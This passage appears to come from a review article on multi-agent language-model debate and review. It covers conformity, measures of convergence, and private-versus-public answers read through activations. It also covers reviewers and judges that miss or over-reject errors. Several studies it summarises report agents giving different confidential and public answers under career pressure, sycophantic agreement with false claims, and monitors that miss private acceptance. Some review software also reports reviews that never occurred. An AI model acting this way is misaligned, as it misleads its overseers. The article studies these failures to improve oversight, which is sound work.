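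The largest losses came in groups without GPT-4o mini. One Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on the exam questions. Two Llama agents and one Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6%, although the stronger model had the majority. Two GPT-4o mini agents with one Mistral lost at most 2.2 points on any test. But a group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on the exams and 3.4 on school mathematics. Each figure comes from 100 questions, drawn five times, with a standard error of about two points, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

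Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, as in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. Wynn and colleagues didn't have agents reconsider alone, however, so agents might have abandoned some of these answers even without peers.

The drop in accuracy may be related to how quickly agents stop disagreeing. Wynn and colleagues report that *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* found that agents disagreed less as debates went on, and that this decline correlated with worse performance. The correlation doesn't establish whether agents gave in to avoid conflict or found the same mistake convincing.

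### How diversity falls over rounds

Researchers track disagreement in several ways. The simplest are the number of distinct answers in a group and, over many questions, the share of groups that are unanimous. Entropy also takes into account how evenly the answers are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents giving each answer. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and rises as answers spread out.

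Suppose five agents work out the cancellation deadline from the contract case, where the right answer is 2 April. Two answer 2 April, two answer 3 April and one answers 4 April. Over three rounds of debate, all five settle on 3 April.

| Round | 2 April (right) | 3 April | 4 April | Distinct answers | Entropy | Anyone right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.52 | Yes |
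| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

If the group had moved to 2 April at the same pace, the number of distinct answers and the entropy in each round would have been the same, and only the last column would have differed. Diversity measures can therefore show that a group converged, but not whether it discarded a mistake or lost the right answer.

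Bertalanič and Fortuna measured this loss by checking whether at least one of the ten agents had the right answer. With Qwen on arithmetic, at least one agent did on 39.7% of problems after the first round, whether the agents would go on to debate or reconsider alone. By the third round, the figure was 70.3% for agents reconsidering alone and 64.5% for agents debating, down from 66.3% in the second. On the exam questions, at least one debating agent had the right answer 74.3% of the time, but the vote picked it only 60.7% of the time. No vote could reach 74.3% without knowing which agent to trust, so the group should not be expected to score that high.

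Batra and colleagues ran the longest debates, in which groups of three identical agents debated a subset of 600 questions for 12 rounds. By the last round, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose agents had reconsidered separately. They also estimated how strongly the agents tended to be right or wrong together and converted this into a number of independent votes, using the same formula as *Odds Law*. After 12 rounds of debate, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, which implies a correlation above 0.9. Three agents that reconsidered separately were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

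A group that always agrees on the right answer would also count as one vote, so a low count doesn't prove harm. It does mean that voting after the debate adds almost nothing to asking one agent. Batra and colleagues also found that when groups in their three-round debates split two to one and then became unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

Debate can make a group slightly more accurate while also making it unanimously wrong more often. After three rounds, groups using two of the models were about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on their first answers. The third model's gain was smaller and could have been chance. But the groups were unanimously wrong on 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more questions than agents that had reconsidered separately. Someone who uses disagreement to decide which questions to check would therefore miss some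 errors after the debate. Keeping the agents' first answers on record would preserve the earlier disagreement.

In creative work, one purpose of using several agents is to get variety. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that when agents' drafts grow alike within a debate, the final outputs of separate debates also resemble one another, however the group chooses the winning draft.

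Debate can leave agents more divided. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of standard debate raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one question set and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another. On questions with no right answer, current models may hardly change their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models, including ones from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, debate 50 questions of political and social opinion. Members' final choices matched their first ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. They reported strong agreement in at least 70% of replies when told to seek common ground, but in less than 20% when told to test one another's positions.

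### Measuring domination and premature convergence

Two groups can reach the same answer in very different ways. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose measures that describe the route. To detect domination, they credit an agent with influence each time another agent adopts its previous answer, and give more credit when a judging model rates the reasons for the switch highly. They then calculate how unevenly influence is spread among *A* agents:

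asymmetry = 1 − *H*(*p*) / log *A*

Here *p* is each agent's share of the total influence. The score is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it. If three agents win eight, one and one switches, all equally well reasoned, the score is 0.42.

Their measure of premature convergence, which they call balance, compares the largest fall in disagreement in any one round with the total fall over the debate, and also penalises groups that swing back and forth:

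balance = (1 − largest fall / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (*T* − 2))

*T* is the number of rounds, counting the first answers. For multiple-choice questions, the falls are in entropy. The contract group's entropy fell by 1.52 in total and by at most 0.72 in one round, and it never rose, so the group's balance is 0.53. If all five agents had agreed after a single exchange, the balance would have been 0, even if they agreed because one of them pointed out that March has 31 days and the others saw the mistake.

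Pitre and colleagues recognise that one agent should sometimes prevail. They designed the measures for debates in which each agent contributes something different, such as simulated meetings about city planning. Human readers who compared pairs of debates on city planning and politics preferred the one with the better combined score 70% to 75% of the time. Whether a debate reached consensus predicted their preference only 51% to 57% of the time, little better than chance.

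The agents debated 100 exam questions in complementary roles, such as sceptic and verifier, and some could consult outside evidence. When the first majority was wrong, groups with high scores recovered the right answer in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for groups with low scores. Part of this difference is built into the measures, because a group can't overturn a majority unless agents change their answers, and well-reasoned changes raise the score. Accuracy also stopped improving, or fell, at the highest scores on several measures. The scores are therefore more useful for finding debates that one agent dominated or that ended too quickly than as targets to maximise.

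### Conditions under which debate helps

The largest gains were on the logic puzzles. A majority vote over the agents' first proposals solved 17.3% of puzzles with four characters, and the group solved 69.3% after debate. With eight characters, the figures were 3.3% and 36.0%. Wu and colleagues didn't test agents that worked through the characters one at a time without peers, so some of the gain may come from that structure and the extra thinking. Individual agents also improved, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the smallest puzzles. In these puzzles, an agent can check each step of a peer's argument against the characters' statements instead of counting how many peers agree. Groups with no clear majority at the start also ended up doing better than other groups of similar strength.

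Differences between models help if they stay visible during the debate. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied pairs of different models looking for errors in other models' responses. If a perfect judge had picked the right side whenever the two disagreed, each pair would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member. Consensus-seeking debates achieved some of this reduction only when the two models had similar ability. When one was much stronger, it tended to give up correct judgments, and the pair scored close to the average of the two. Debates that made agents defend opposing sides did far worse, because the agents made overconfident claims and misrepresented the evidence.

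Chen and colleagues did better with a protocol that rewarded neither agreement nor victory. They asked the agents to add missing evidence, concede correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims, and the protocol checked the agents' quotations against the source text. A judge then read the whole exchange, including the remaining disagreements. Averaged over six pairs, this was the only form of debate that beat the stronger agent working alone, and it also beat repeated sampling from one agent with the same token budget. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* reports a similar advantage over majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions when debates started with a more varied pool of answers and agents stated calibrated confidence.

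Debate can also help when the participants have different information. Qian describes a 2024 experiment in which Kenton and colleagues had models debate in front of a weaker judge. Debate worked better than asking the judge directly when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on tasks without this difference in information. Copies of one model that have all been given the same question start with much less information to exchange.

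## Whether agents that give in have changed their minds

When a debate ends in agreement, its transcript shows what the agents said but not whether they were persuaded. In the contract case, the agent that moved from 2 April to 3 April may have come to treat 3 April as correct, or it may only have repeated the group's answer. Social psychologists call it private acceptance when people come to believe what the group says, and public compliance when they only say it.

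Whether an agent that gives in was persuaded or only complied matters when someone counts stated agreement as evidence. Suppose four agents give the same wrong date, one of them after first disagreeing. If that agent only complied, it still disagrees, and a secret ballot might reveal this. If the others persuaded it, it would give the same wrong date in a secret ballot. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by asking agents in private and by examining the models' internal workings.

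### What agents say in private

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave copies of GPT-3.5 different national identities and had groups of five discuss questions from international opinion surveys. Each agent answered privately before the discussion and again afterwards. Agents that started a debate alone against four who agreed with each other returned to their original answer in 46.5% of cases. On average, 43% of the opinions these agents voiced in the debate differed from that answer.

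Baltaji and colleagues interpret such reversals as conformity without a real change of opinion. But pressure from a majority can't be the whole explanation, because the reversals were even more common in groups where all five agents had started with the same answer. In those groups, 71% of the agents that ended with that answer had voiced something else during the discussion. After debates, 15.6% of the private answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion. GPT-3.5 may just have been bad at keeping to a role.

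*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) looked for pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others support it. It used 100 scenarios, such as a neighbourhood association planning to phase out petrol leaf blowers. In each, 16 of the 20 agents had instructions giving them a private opinion against the policy, and the other four had instructions to support it. The agents first gave their true opinion in private, then discussed the policy for two rounds.

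Across eight models, between 64% (GPT-4o mini) and 94% (Kimi-K2.7) of the agents that opposed the policy made neutral or supportive public statements. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88% whether a few people had casually mentioned the policy or a chief executive or government had ordered it. After the discussion, YS privately asked agents from three models how many members opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average guess was 66% for GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7.

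The instructions may have produced much of this, because they told the opposed agents that other people seemed to be in favour and that the agents' own goal was to fit in. The instructions don't explain all of it, since conformity ranged from 52% to 92% when YS removed both statements. However, YS counted even neutral remarks as conforming. The prompt also supplied the agents' private opinions, so an agent that repeated its opinion in private was following the prompt. YS asked for that opinion only before the discussion, and its results therefore don't show whether the agents still opposed the policy afterwards.

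If agents kept quiet because they thought they were alone, learning that they weren't should have led them to speak up. In another test, one agent told the group that an anonymous poll had found 80% of them privately opposed. Public opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in 36% of scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B, 25% with GPT-4o and none with Kimi-K2.7. With GPT-4o, a vaguer remark that several people shared the speaker's concerns produced a rise that large in 64% of scenarios. The agents don't seem to have been dissenters who would speak up once they knew they were the majority.

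Changing only the audience is a cleaner way to test for compliance. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents discussed decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave one answer that it was told the other agent would never see, and another for the shared conversation. Without added pressure, the two answers took different sides about 3% of the time. When agreeing with the other agent would help the agent's career or funding, the figure was about 40%, ranging from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues say that the confidential answers do not give privileged access to what a model believes.

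On factual questions, agents can also privately accept a false answer without endorsing it in public. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a fact for 16 rounds while three of them kept asserting the same false answer. The other seven gave that answer in private on 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the chat on only 19.7%. Many asked questions, hedged or ignored the claim. The researchers then asked the agents separately for their own answer and for the group's conclusion. Of the false private answers, 86.4% stayed false when the agents were asked for their own view, so most of these answers weren't just summaries of the conversation. A monitor that read only the chat would have underestimated how often the agents privately accepted the false answer.

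The studies may have reached opposite results because their tasks differed. YS and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues used matters of opinion and wrote a social penalty for disagreement into the prompt, while Huang and colleagues used questions of fact, where a model can treat a peer's claim as evidence.

All these private answers are limited as evidence of whether a model was persuaded. A participant in Asch's experiment still remembers the lines after leaving, but a model that isn't retrained has only its fixed training and the text in front of it. If the researcher leaves the discussion in that text, the private answer is one more response to the discussion. If the researcher removes it, the model will tend to return to its original answer because the peers' claims are gone, whether or not they had persuaded it.

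### Reading an unstated premise

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examines the model's internal state using questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. The model has to get from the building to Spain, then from Spain to Madrid. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain, so if the model's internal state points to Spain, the model must have worked that out itself.

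The agent first answered alone, and Ni and Zou kept only the questions it got right. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which is the right answer to a different question. A moderator asked the agent to answer again, and Ni and Zou examined the model's activations at the point where its new answer would begin. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

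Ni and Zou interpreted them with the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026. To build it, researchers measure how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the model's chance of saying each word, now or later, averaged over many unrelated texts. They can then rank all the words by how strongly the activations at a given moment push the model towards saying them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the ranking although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

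Ni and Zou measured how often the unstated premise, Spain in this example, was among the 100 highest-ranked words out of more than 128,000, and subtracted how often an unrelated premise was. The table's "premise reading" is this difference in percentage points for agents that gave in. In one version the agent could see its own earlier answer, and in the other a placeholder hid it.

| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Premise reading, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Premise reading, answer hidden |
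|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 | 89% | 43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 | 36% | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 | 73% | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 | 71% | 25 |

The premise was still readable in all four models when the agent's earlier answer was hidden, so the agent could not have been recovering Spain from "Madrid" in the transcript. It was also readable when the agent had not answered before hearing its peers. The model can therefore work out the premise of the right answer from the question alone, even as it states the wrong one. Giving in did weaken the signal, which was lower in every model than when the peers agreed with the agent on the same questions, by about a tenth in Qwen3.5-4B and by nearly three quarters in Gemma.

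The experiment covered only harmful revisions, so it can't show whether agents that switch to a right answer have accepted it. Such an agent might also be repeating its peers while its activations still point to its earlier mistake.

### Why a represented premise is not a belief

Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters, but they stress that the dissent is a represented premise, not a belief. The same agents also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, such as Italy, more often than an unrelated one, by 40 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 21 in Gemma. That evidence alone could equally mean that they had accepted the group's view. Finding Spain among the top 100 words is also a loose test. With only the top ten words, the reading fell to 12 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other models.

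A belief should also affect what the agent does. Ni and Zou tested this by strengthening the pattern for the original premise in agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely in 41% of trials, compared with 8% when they strengthened the pattern for an unrelated premise. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, close enough that the difference is uncertain, and in Gemma and Llama the intervention had no effect. They chose the best strength after seeing the results. The evidence that agents comply without changing their minds is therefore reasonably good for the small Qwen model and weak for the others.

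A low reading doesn't show that an agent was persuaded, either. In a control test, a coordinator told every agent to state a wrong answer whatever it believed. Although these agents were only complying, the reading was between 0 and 4 points in every model except Qwen3.5-4B, where it was 25. The reading may be low because an agent that knows what it has to say never works out its own answer.

Other parts of the project failed. Ni and Zou had first tried to read the agent's preferred letter on multiple-choice questions, but when a coordinator dictated the letter, their method never ranked the agent's own choice first in 1,000 cases. They also tried using the internal readings as votes in free debates among three copies of a model. After one round, the most common stated answer was right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 79% for the most common internal answer.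 So even where silent dissent exists, counting it doesn't necessarily improve the decision.

### Hiding a view or following the format

A simpler explanation is that the agent has no view to hide and is continuing a text in which several speakers have given the same answer. Such texts usually go on with that answer. Baltaji and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that the other speakers are just part of the model's prompt. It would also explain why Hu and Qu found that a repeated answer with no speaker moved models about as much as named peers did.

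*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared chat models with their base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to please users. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base models gave up right answers at least as often as the chat models. The position of the peers' text in the conversation also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 76% of its right answers when three peers' arguments arrived in a user's message, and 98% when the same arguments appeared as its own earlier messages or as output from a tool. When the arguments were deliberately bad, it abandoned 30% when they came in a user's message, 93% when they appeared as its own messages and nearly 100% when they appeared as tool output. A model that was weighing the arguments, or worrying about its peers, would have little reason to respond so differently depending on where the arguments appeared.

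Some evidence also suggests that models detect errors they go along with. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined models agreeing with a user's false claim. A small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, responded much as they did when the model judged a false statement on its own. Disabling these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy in judging facts, so the heads had been reducing agreement. The study tested agreement with single users, however, not with groups of peers.

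A model can detect an error without using that information. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that on logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had rejected when asked to check them. In a Llama model, the verdict could be read from the activations, but pushing the activations towards or away from it hardly changed the answer. The same intervention did change a Gemma model's answers. The Llama model rejects the proposed answer when asked to check it, so it has not been persuaded. It isn't hiding its view either, because the verdict has almost no effect on the answer it gives.

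The format explanation probably accounts for most of the switching on factual questions. It doesn't explain the results of Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, whose agents responded to the same conversation differently depending on who would see their answers. A model could have learned to do this from text in which people speak more freely in private, so the results show that the audience affects an agent's answer, but not that the private answer is the real one.

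An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the audience and the format independently, then asking a question that depends on the premise. Suppose an agent has agreed with its peers that the capital of the country in question is Rome, and the experimenter asks which language most people there speak. An agent that accepted its peers' premise should say Italian, while one that only complied should say Spanish, at least in private. If the answers change when the peers' words appear as a log file instead of as messages, but not when the reader of the reply changes, the agent is following the format.

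*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tests whether a model uses a false fact from its prompt in later tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when a user pushes back, and whether words such as "false" rank highly under the Jacobian lens as it answers. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact, it nearly always cited the prompt as its source, and the lens showed such words well above their usual level. Researchers could look for the same signs in an agent that repeats its peers' answer.

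## Agents given the job of reviewer, auditor or moderator

When one agent reviews an answer produced by another (the executor), the review corrects an error only if the reviewer notices it and objects, and the executor then changes its answer.

Each of these steps can fail. In the contract case, a reviewer might read "3 April" without counting the days in March. It might see the mistake but approve the answer anyway, because a senior agent already has. Or it might reject the answer and explain why, only for the executor to send the customer the same date. The customer gets the wrong deadline every time, so researchers need separate measures to find out which step failed:

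recall = P(reviewer rejects | work is wrong)

false rejection rate = P(reviewer rejects | work is right)

uptake = P(executor changes its work | work is wrong and reviewer rejects it)

Recall measures noticing and objecting together, because a reviewer that notices an error but doesn't report it scores the same as one that misses it. High uptake doesn't guarantee a correction, since the executor may replace one wrong answer with another.

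### One executor and three reviewers

Tests of review usually hold the reviewer's ability fixed, but *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) varied it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer either accepted each solution or rejected it with a written critique, and after a rejection Flash-Lite revised its answer once. All the reviewers judged the same 100 solutions. They were another copy of Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-20b (a mid-sized open model from OpenAI), and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself.

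| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Recall | False rejection rate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – | – | – | – |
| Same model | 58% | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The executor's own model caught more errors than the outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, but it also rejected more correct solutions. It rejected 59 solutions, 18 of which were right, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 28, only one of which was right. Self-review raised accuracy by 6 points, which could be chance. Outside review raised it by 12 points, which is statistically significant, although the difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers is not. The evidence is firmer that self-review rejects more right answers. On 17 problems, it rejected a right answer that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never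 happened.

As a reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B changed no final answers and doubled the number of tokens used. Its approvals still read like reviews, and one praised a solution for correctly calculating an area and arriving at 6, when the answer was 133. Self-review could be just as fluent when it was wrong. One self-review rejected a correct answer of 17 with an argument about the nine-point circle, a standard construction in geometry, and the executor changed the answer to 7.

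An auditor's confidence may not reveal serious reasoning failures. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one agent construct an answer and another audit it, then tested how well each agent's confidence in its own words could identify such failures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the constructor's confidence scored 0.80 and the auditor's only 0.63.

Self-review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, but the executor kept 15 of them, so only three became wrong. If it had changed all 18 and got each one wrong, accuracy would have been 43%, lower than with no review. Tanveer calls the executor's resistance to critiques "revision inertia", but the executor did change 32 of the 41 wrong answers (78%) that self-review rejected. It may have been able to tell good critiques from bad ones, or it may just have been more confident in its correct answers.

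This was a small pilot with one executor and one kind of problem. Its only capable outside reviewer was gpt-oss-20b, so it can't show whether that model did better because it came from another model family or because it was better at judging these problems. A rate limit also cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which the software counted as approvals. This lowers the measured recall and could hide some false rejections.

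*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a call to another model counts as a trustworthy review only if the system can show that the reviewer received all the material, gave a usable response and came from a separate provider. Testing revealed three ways the paper's own software could report a successful review when none had taken place.

### Rejecting too much and too little

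A reviewer that approves everything is an obvious failure, but one that rejects too much can leave a system worse off than having no reviewer. Whether it does depends on how good the executor is:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recall × *c* − *a* × false rejection rate × *d*

Here *a* is the share of answers that are right before review, *c* is the share of rejected wrong answers that end up right, and *d* is the share of rejected right answers that end up wrong. For self-review in Tanveer's experiment, the gain is 0.48 × 0.85 × 0.22 − 0.52 × 0.35 × 0.17 ≈ 0.06, or the 6 points in the table.

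If the same reviewer, with the same rates, checked an executor that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by more than 3 points, because the reviewer would have few errors to catch and many right answers to wrongly reject. It would break even with an executor that was right about three quarters of the time. The outside reviewer's rates would still add 2.5 points at 90%. False rejections therefore matter more as executors improve.

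Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge, without running the code, whether programs met their written requirements. The study used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models frequently rejected correct programs, and they made more misjudgments when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. Jin and Chen suggest that such prompts encourage models to look for faults. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have led the models to expect a fault.

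Other reviewers accept too much. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs, a false rejection rate below 4%, but their recall on invalid outputs was below 25%. Measuring only one of these rates would give a misleading picture of the judges.

Judges in one company's systems have both passed faulty work and failed good work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that kept claiming memory in a busy loop without releasing it, and so would eventually crash. A human expert gave its robustness 1 out of 5, but the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional style. Another program contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and described the error handling as defensive, so it had seen the faulty code but mistaken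 the fault for a strength. In a contract review, a judge failed an agent that had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, because the agent hadn't also flagged a stray semicolon.

The company rewrote the code-quality judge's instructions four times to correct it, but the share of scores that exactly matched the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. It then left the instructions unchanged and made the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised the share to 51.9%. A judge that gives its score first may then just justify it. Most of the reference scores came from another model tuned to agree with human experts, so the gain partly reflects closer agreement between models.

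### Objections that change nothing

An objection can be right and still have no effect. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of Tanveer's outside reviewer, on 4,181 olympiad problems. In the pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, an executor answered it, and a reviewer approved the answer or sent it back. In the group discussion, three agents worked on one shared answer and submitted it only when all three approved. Both systems could try again if a separate evaluator marked the submission wrong.

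| | Pipeline with reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Valid objections that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Right answers kept after a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more often right, but the executor left its answer unchanged after two thirds of the valid objections. In one case, the reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. The pipeline was also better at resisting false objections, so its low rate of revision was not purely a defect. The group acted on more objections partly because its rules don't let an answer go forward while a member objects. The group also used about 50% more tokens.

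Yang and colleagues then tried to make the executor respond by requiring it to acknowledge each critique, but uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5% and final accuracy from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy the requirement by writing an acknowledgement and keeping its answer. When they instead placed the critique directly in the executor's working text, accuracy rose to 86.3% even though uptake was only 22.7%, so uptake doesn't explain all the differences in accuracy.

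The executor disregarded most valid criticism, which seems at odds with the scripted-peer experiments, where small models gave up most of their right answers after reading a wrong one with no explanation. The difference may be partly due to where the criticism appeared. The pipeline delivered it in a separate advice field, and Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the same text could influence a model far more or less depending on its position in the conversation.

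Even when an agent acts on a doubt, its new answer is often wrong. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tracked five models as they debated or reviewed their own work on mathematics and science questions. Depending on the model and the test, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong. The rate at which agents changed their answers in debates ranged from 1.3% to 21%.

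These figures are less bad than they sound, because nearly all the changes started from a wrong answer, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. In debates among copies of GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 37% to 45%. In Tanveer's experiment, 74% of changed answers ended up wrong after self-review and 50% after the outside review. Changing one wrong answer to another mainly wastes effort and gives the false impression that someone has fixed the problem.

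In a commercial system, an objection may never reach anyone who could act on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. A language-model judge scored each test conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies, and an automatic gate then passed or failed the conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while a human review found 23 defects. In another batch, the system caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found.

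In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's basket or the step at which customers confirm an order, and the judge scored 113 of them under brand tone because it had no category for such faults. None of the notes had any effect because nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke one of a few fixed rules.

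Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the main failure was in recording and acting on defects, not in noticing them. But the judge raised a suspicion in 57% of conversations, while two people who separately labelled a sample of 80 found defects in 15 and 9. Many of these suspicions were probably false alarms, and the system could have rejected far too much if they had fed directly into the gate, which rejected almost nothing.

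### An auditor and a moderator with wrong colleagues

A reviewer may also face a colleague whose standing makes an objection less likely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a pipeline of five agents to choose between two treatment plans for a patient:

1. An agent adds risk scores to the patient's record.
2. An agent applies clinical guidelines and recommends Plan A, which is right.
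3. An agent playing a senior clinician, with strong biases written into its prompt, recommends Plan B.
4. An auditor checks the record.
5. A summariser issues the final plan.

In one condition, the final plan was right in all ten runs. In the other, the researchers told the auditor and the summariser that the clinician was highly experienced, while noting that authorities can be wrong, and the final plan was wrong in all ten runs. The clinician gave the same biased recommendation in both conditions, so the difference came from how the later agents treated it. In the earlier experiments on role names in conversation, by contrast, a label worked largely by making the agent that held it more stubborn.

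The auditor was a weaker safeguard than its name suggests. Its instructions limited it to procedural checks for fatal allergies, absolute contraindications and dosing errors, and told it not to add clinical reasoning. Plan B was the wrong treatment but looked safe, so an auditor that followed these instructions would have caught few errors of this kind, whatever it thought of the clinician. However, the auditor sided with Plan A when it had no description of the clinician, so the description also affected its decision. Because the researchers designed the scenario around a biased clinician, the results show that one sentence can reverse a pipeline's decision, but not how often real pipelines would go wrong in this way.

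Huang, Jiang and colleagues also tested a moderator, an agent that hears both sides and decides. Ten agents debated why a new smartphone was overheating. Analysts, who had read thousands of customer complaints, wanted to limit the processor's speed. Engineers, who had diagnostic logs, wanted to repair a software fault, which was the right answer. The researchers varied which side had the seven-to-three majority and which remedy the moderator favoured at the start.

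When the moderator began on the engineers' side and seven analysts opposed it, it had switched to the analysts' wrong answer by the end of all four runs. When it began on the analysts' side and seven engineers opposed it, it switched to the right answer in three of four runs. It never changed its answer when it began on the side of an engineer majority. With so few runs, the difference between four and three is not meaningful. The moderator seems to have followed the majority whether it was right or wrong, although a count of complaints about heat is weak evidence of what causes the heat.

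A related experiment used a false news story that was popular with large outlets. Seven agents searched quickly and gave weight to well-known, widely shared sources, while three checked specialist sources. A summariser, told to weigh the evidence and decide, called the story true in six of ten runs. The false side had both more agents and more impressive-looking sources, so the experiment can't show which misled the summariser.

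### Reviewers that can run a test

Agents that review code can often run it, but they seldom do. In the benchmark *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), reviewing agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running code. On one task, every model deferred to a code comment and the code author's description, which both stated what a condition was supposed to do, and approved the condition even though it was faulty.

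Adding agents to code review doesn't by itself seem to improve the quality of reviews. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed code changes in 207 projects. Decisions were sometimes faster where agents took part, but the reviews were no better.

Results were more encouraging when the reviewer could test the work and was told to do so. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven recent coding models. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and decides when its work is finished. In four of the 17 designs, a separate critic received the task and the agent's changes but started without the agent's conversation history, although two of the four also supplied a record of the agent's steps. The critic could run its own checks in the same workspace but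 couldn't alter the work. It sent its findings to the agent, which then revised its work. The table shows the change in average accuracy on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and on repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified).

| Who checks, and when | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 points |
| The agent, after reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 points | −0.3 to +3.6 points |
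| The agent, when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 points | −0.5 to +6.2 points |
| A separate critic, before acceptance | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points |

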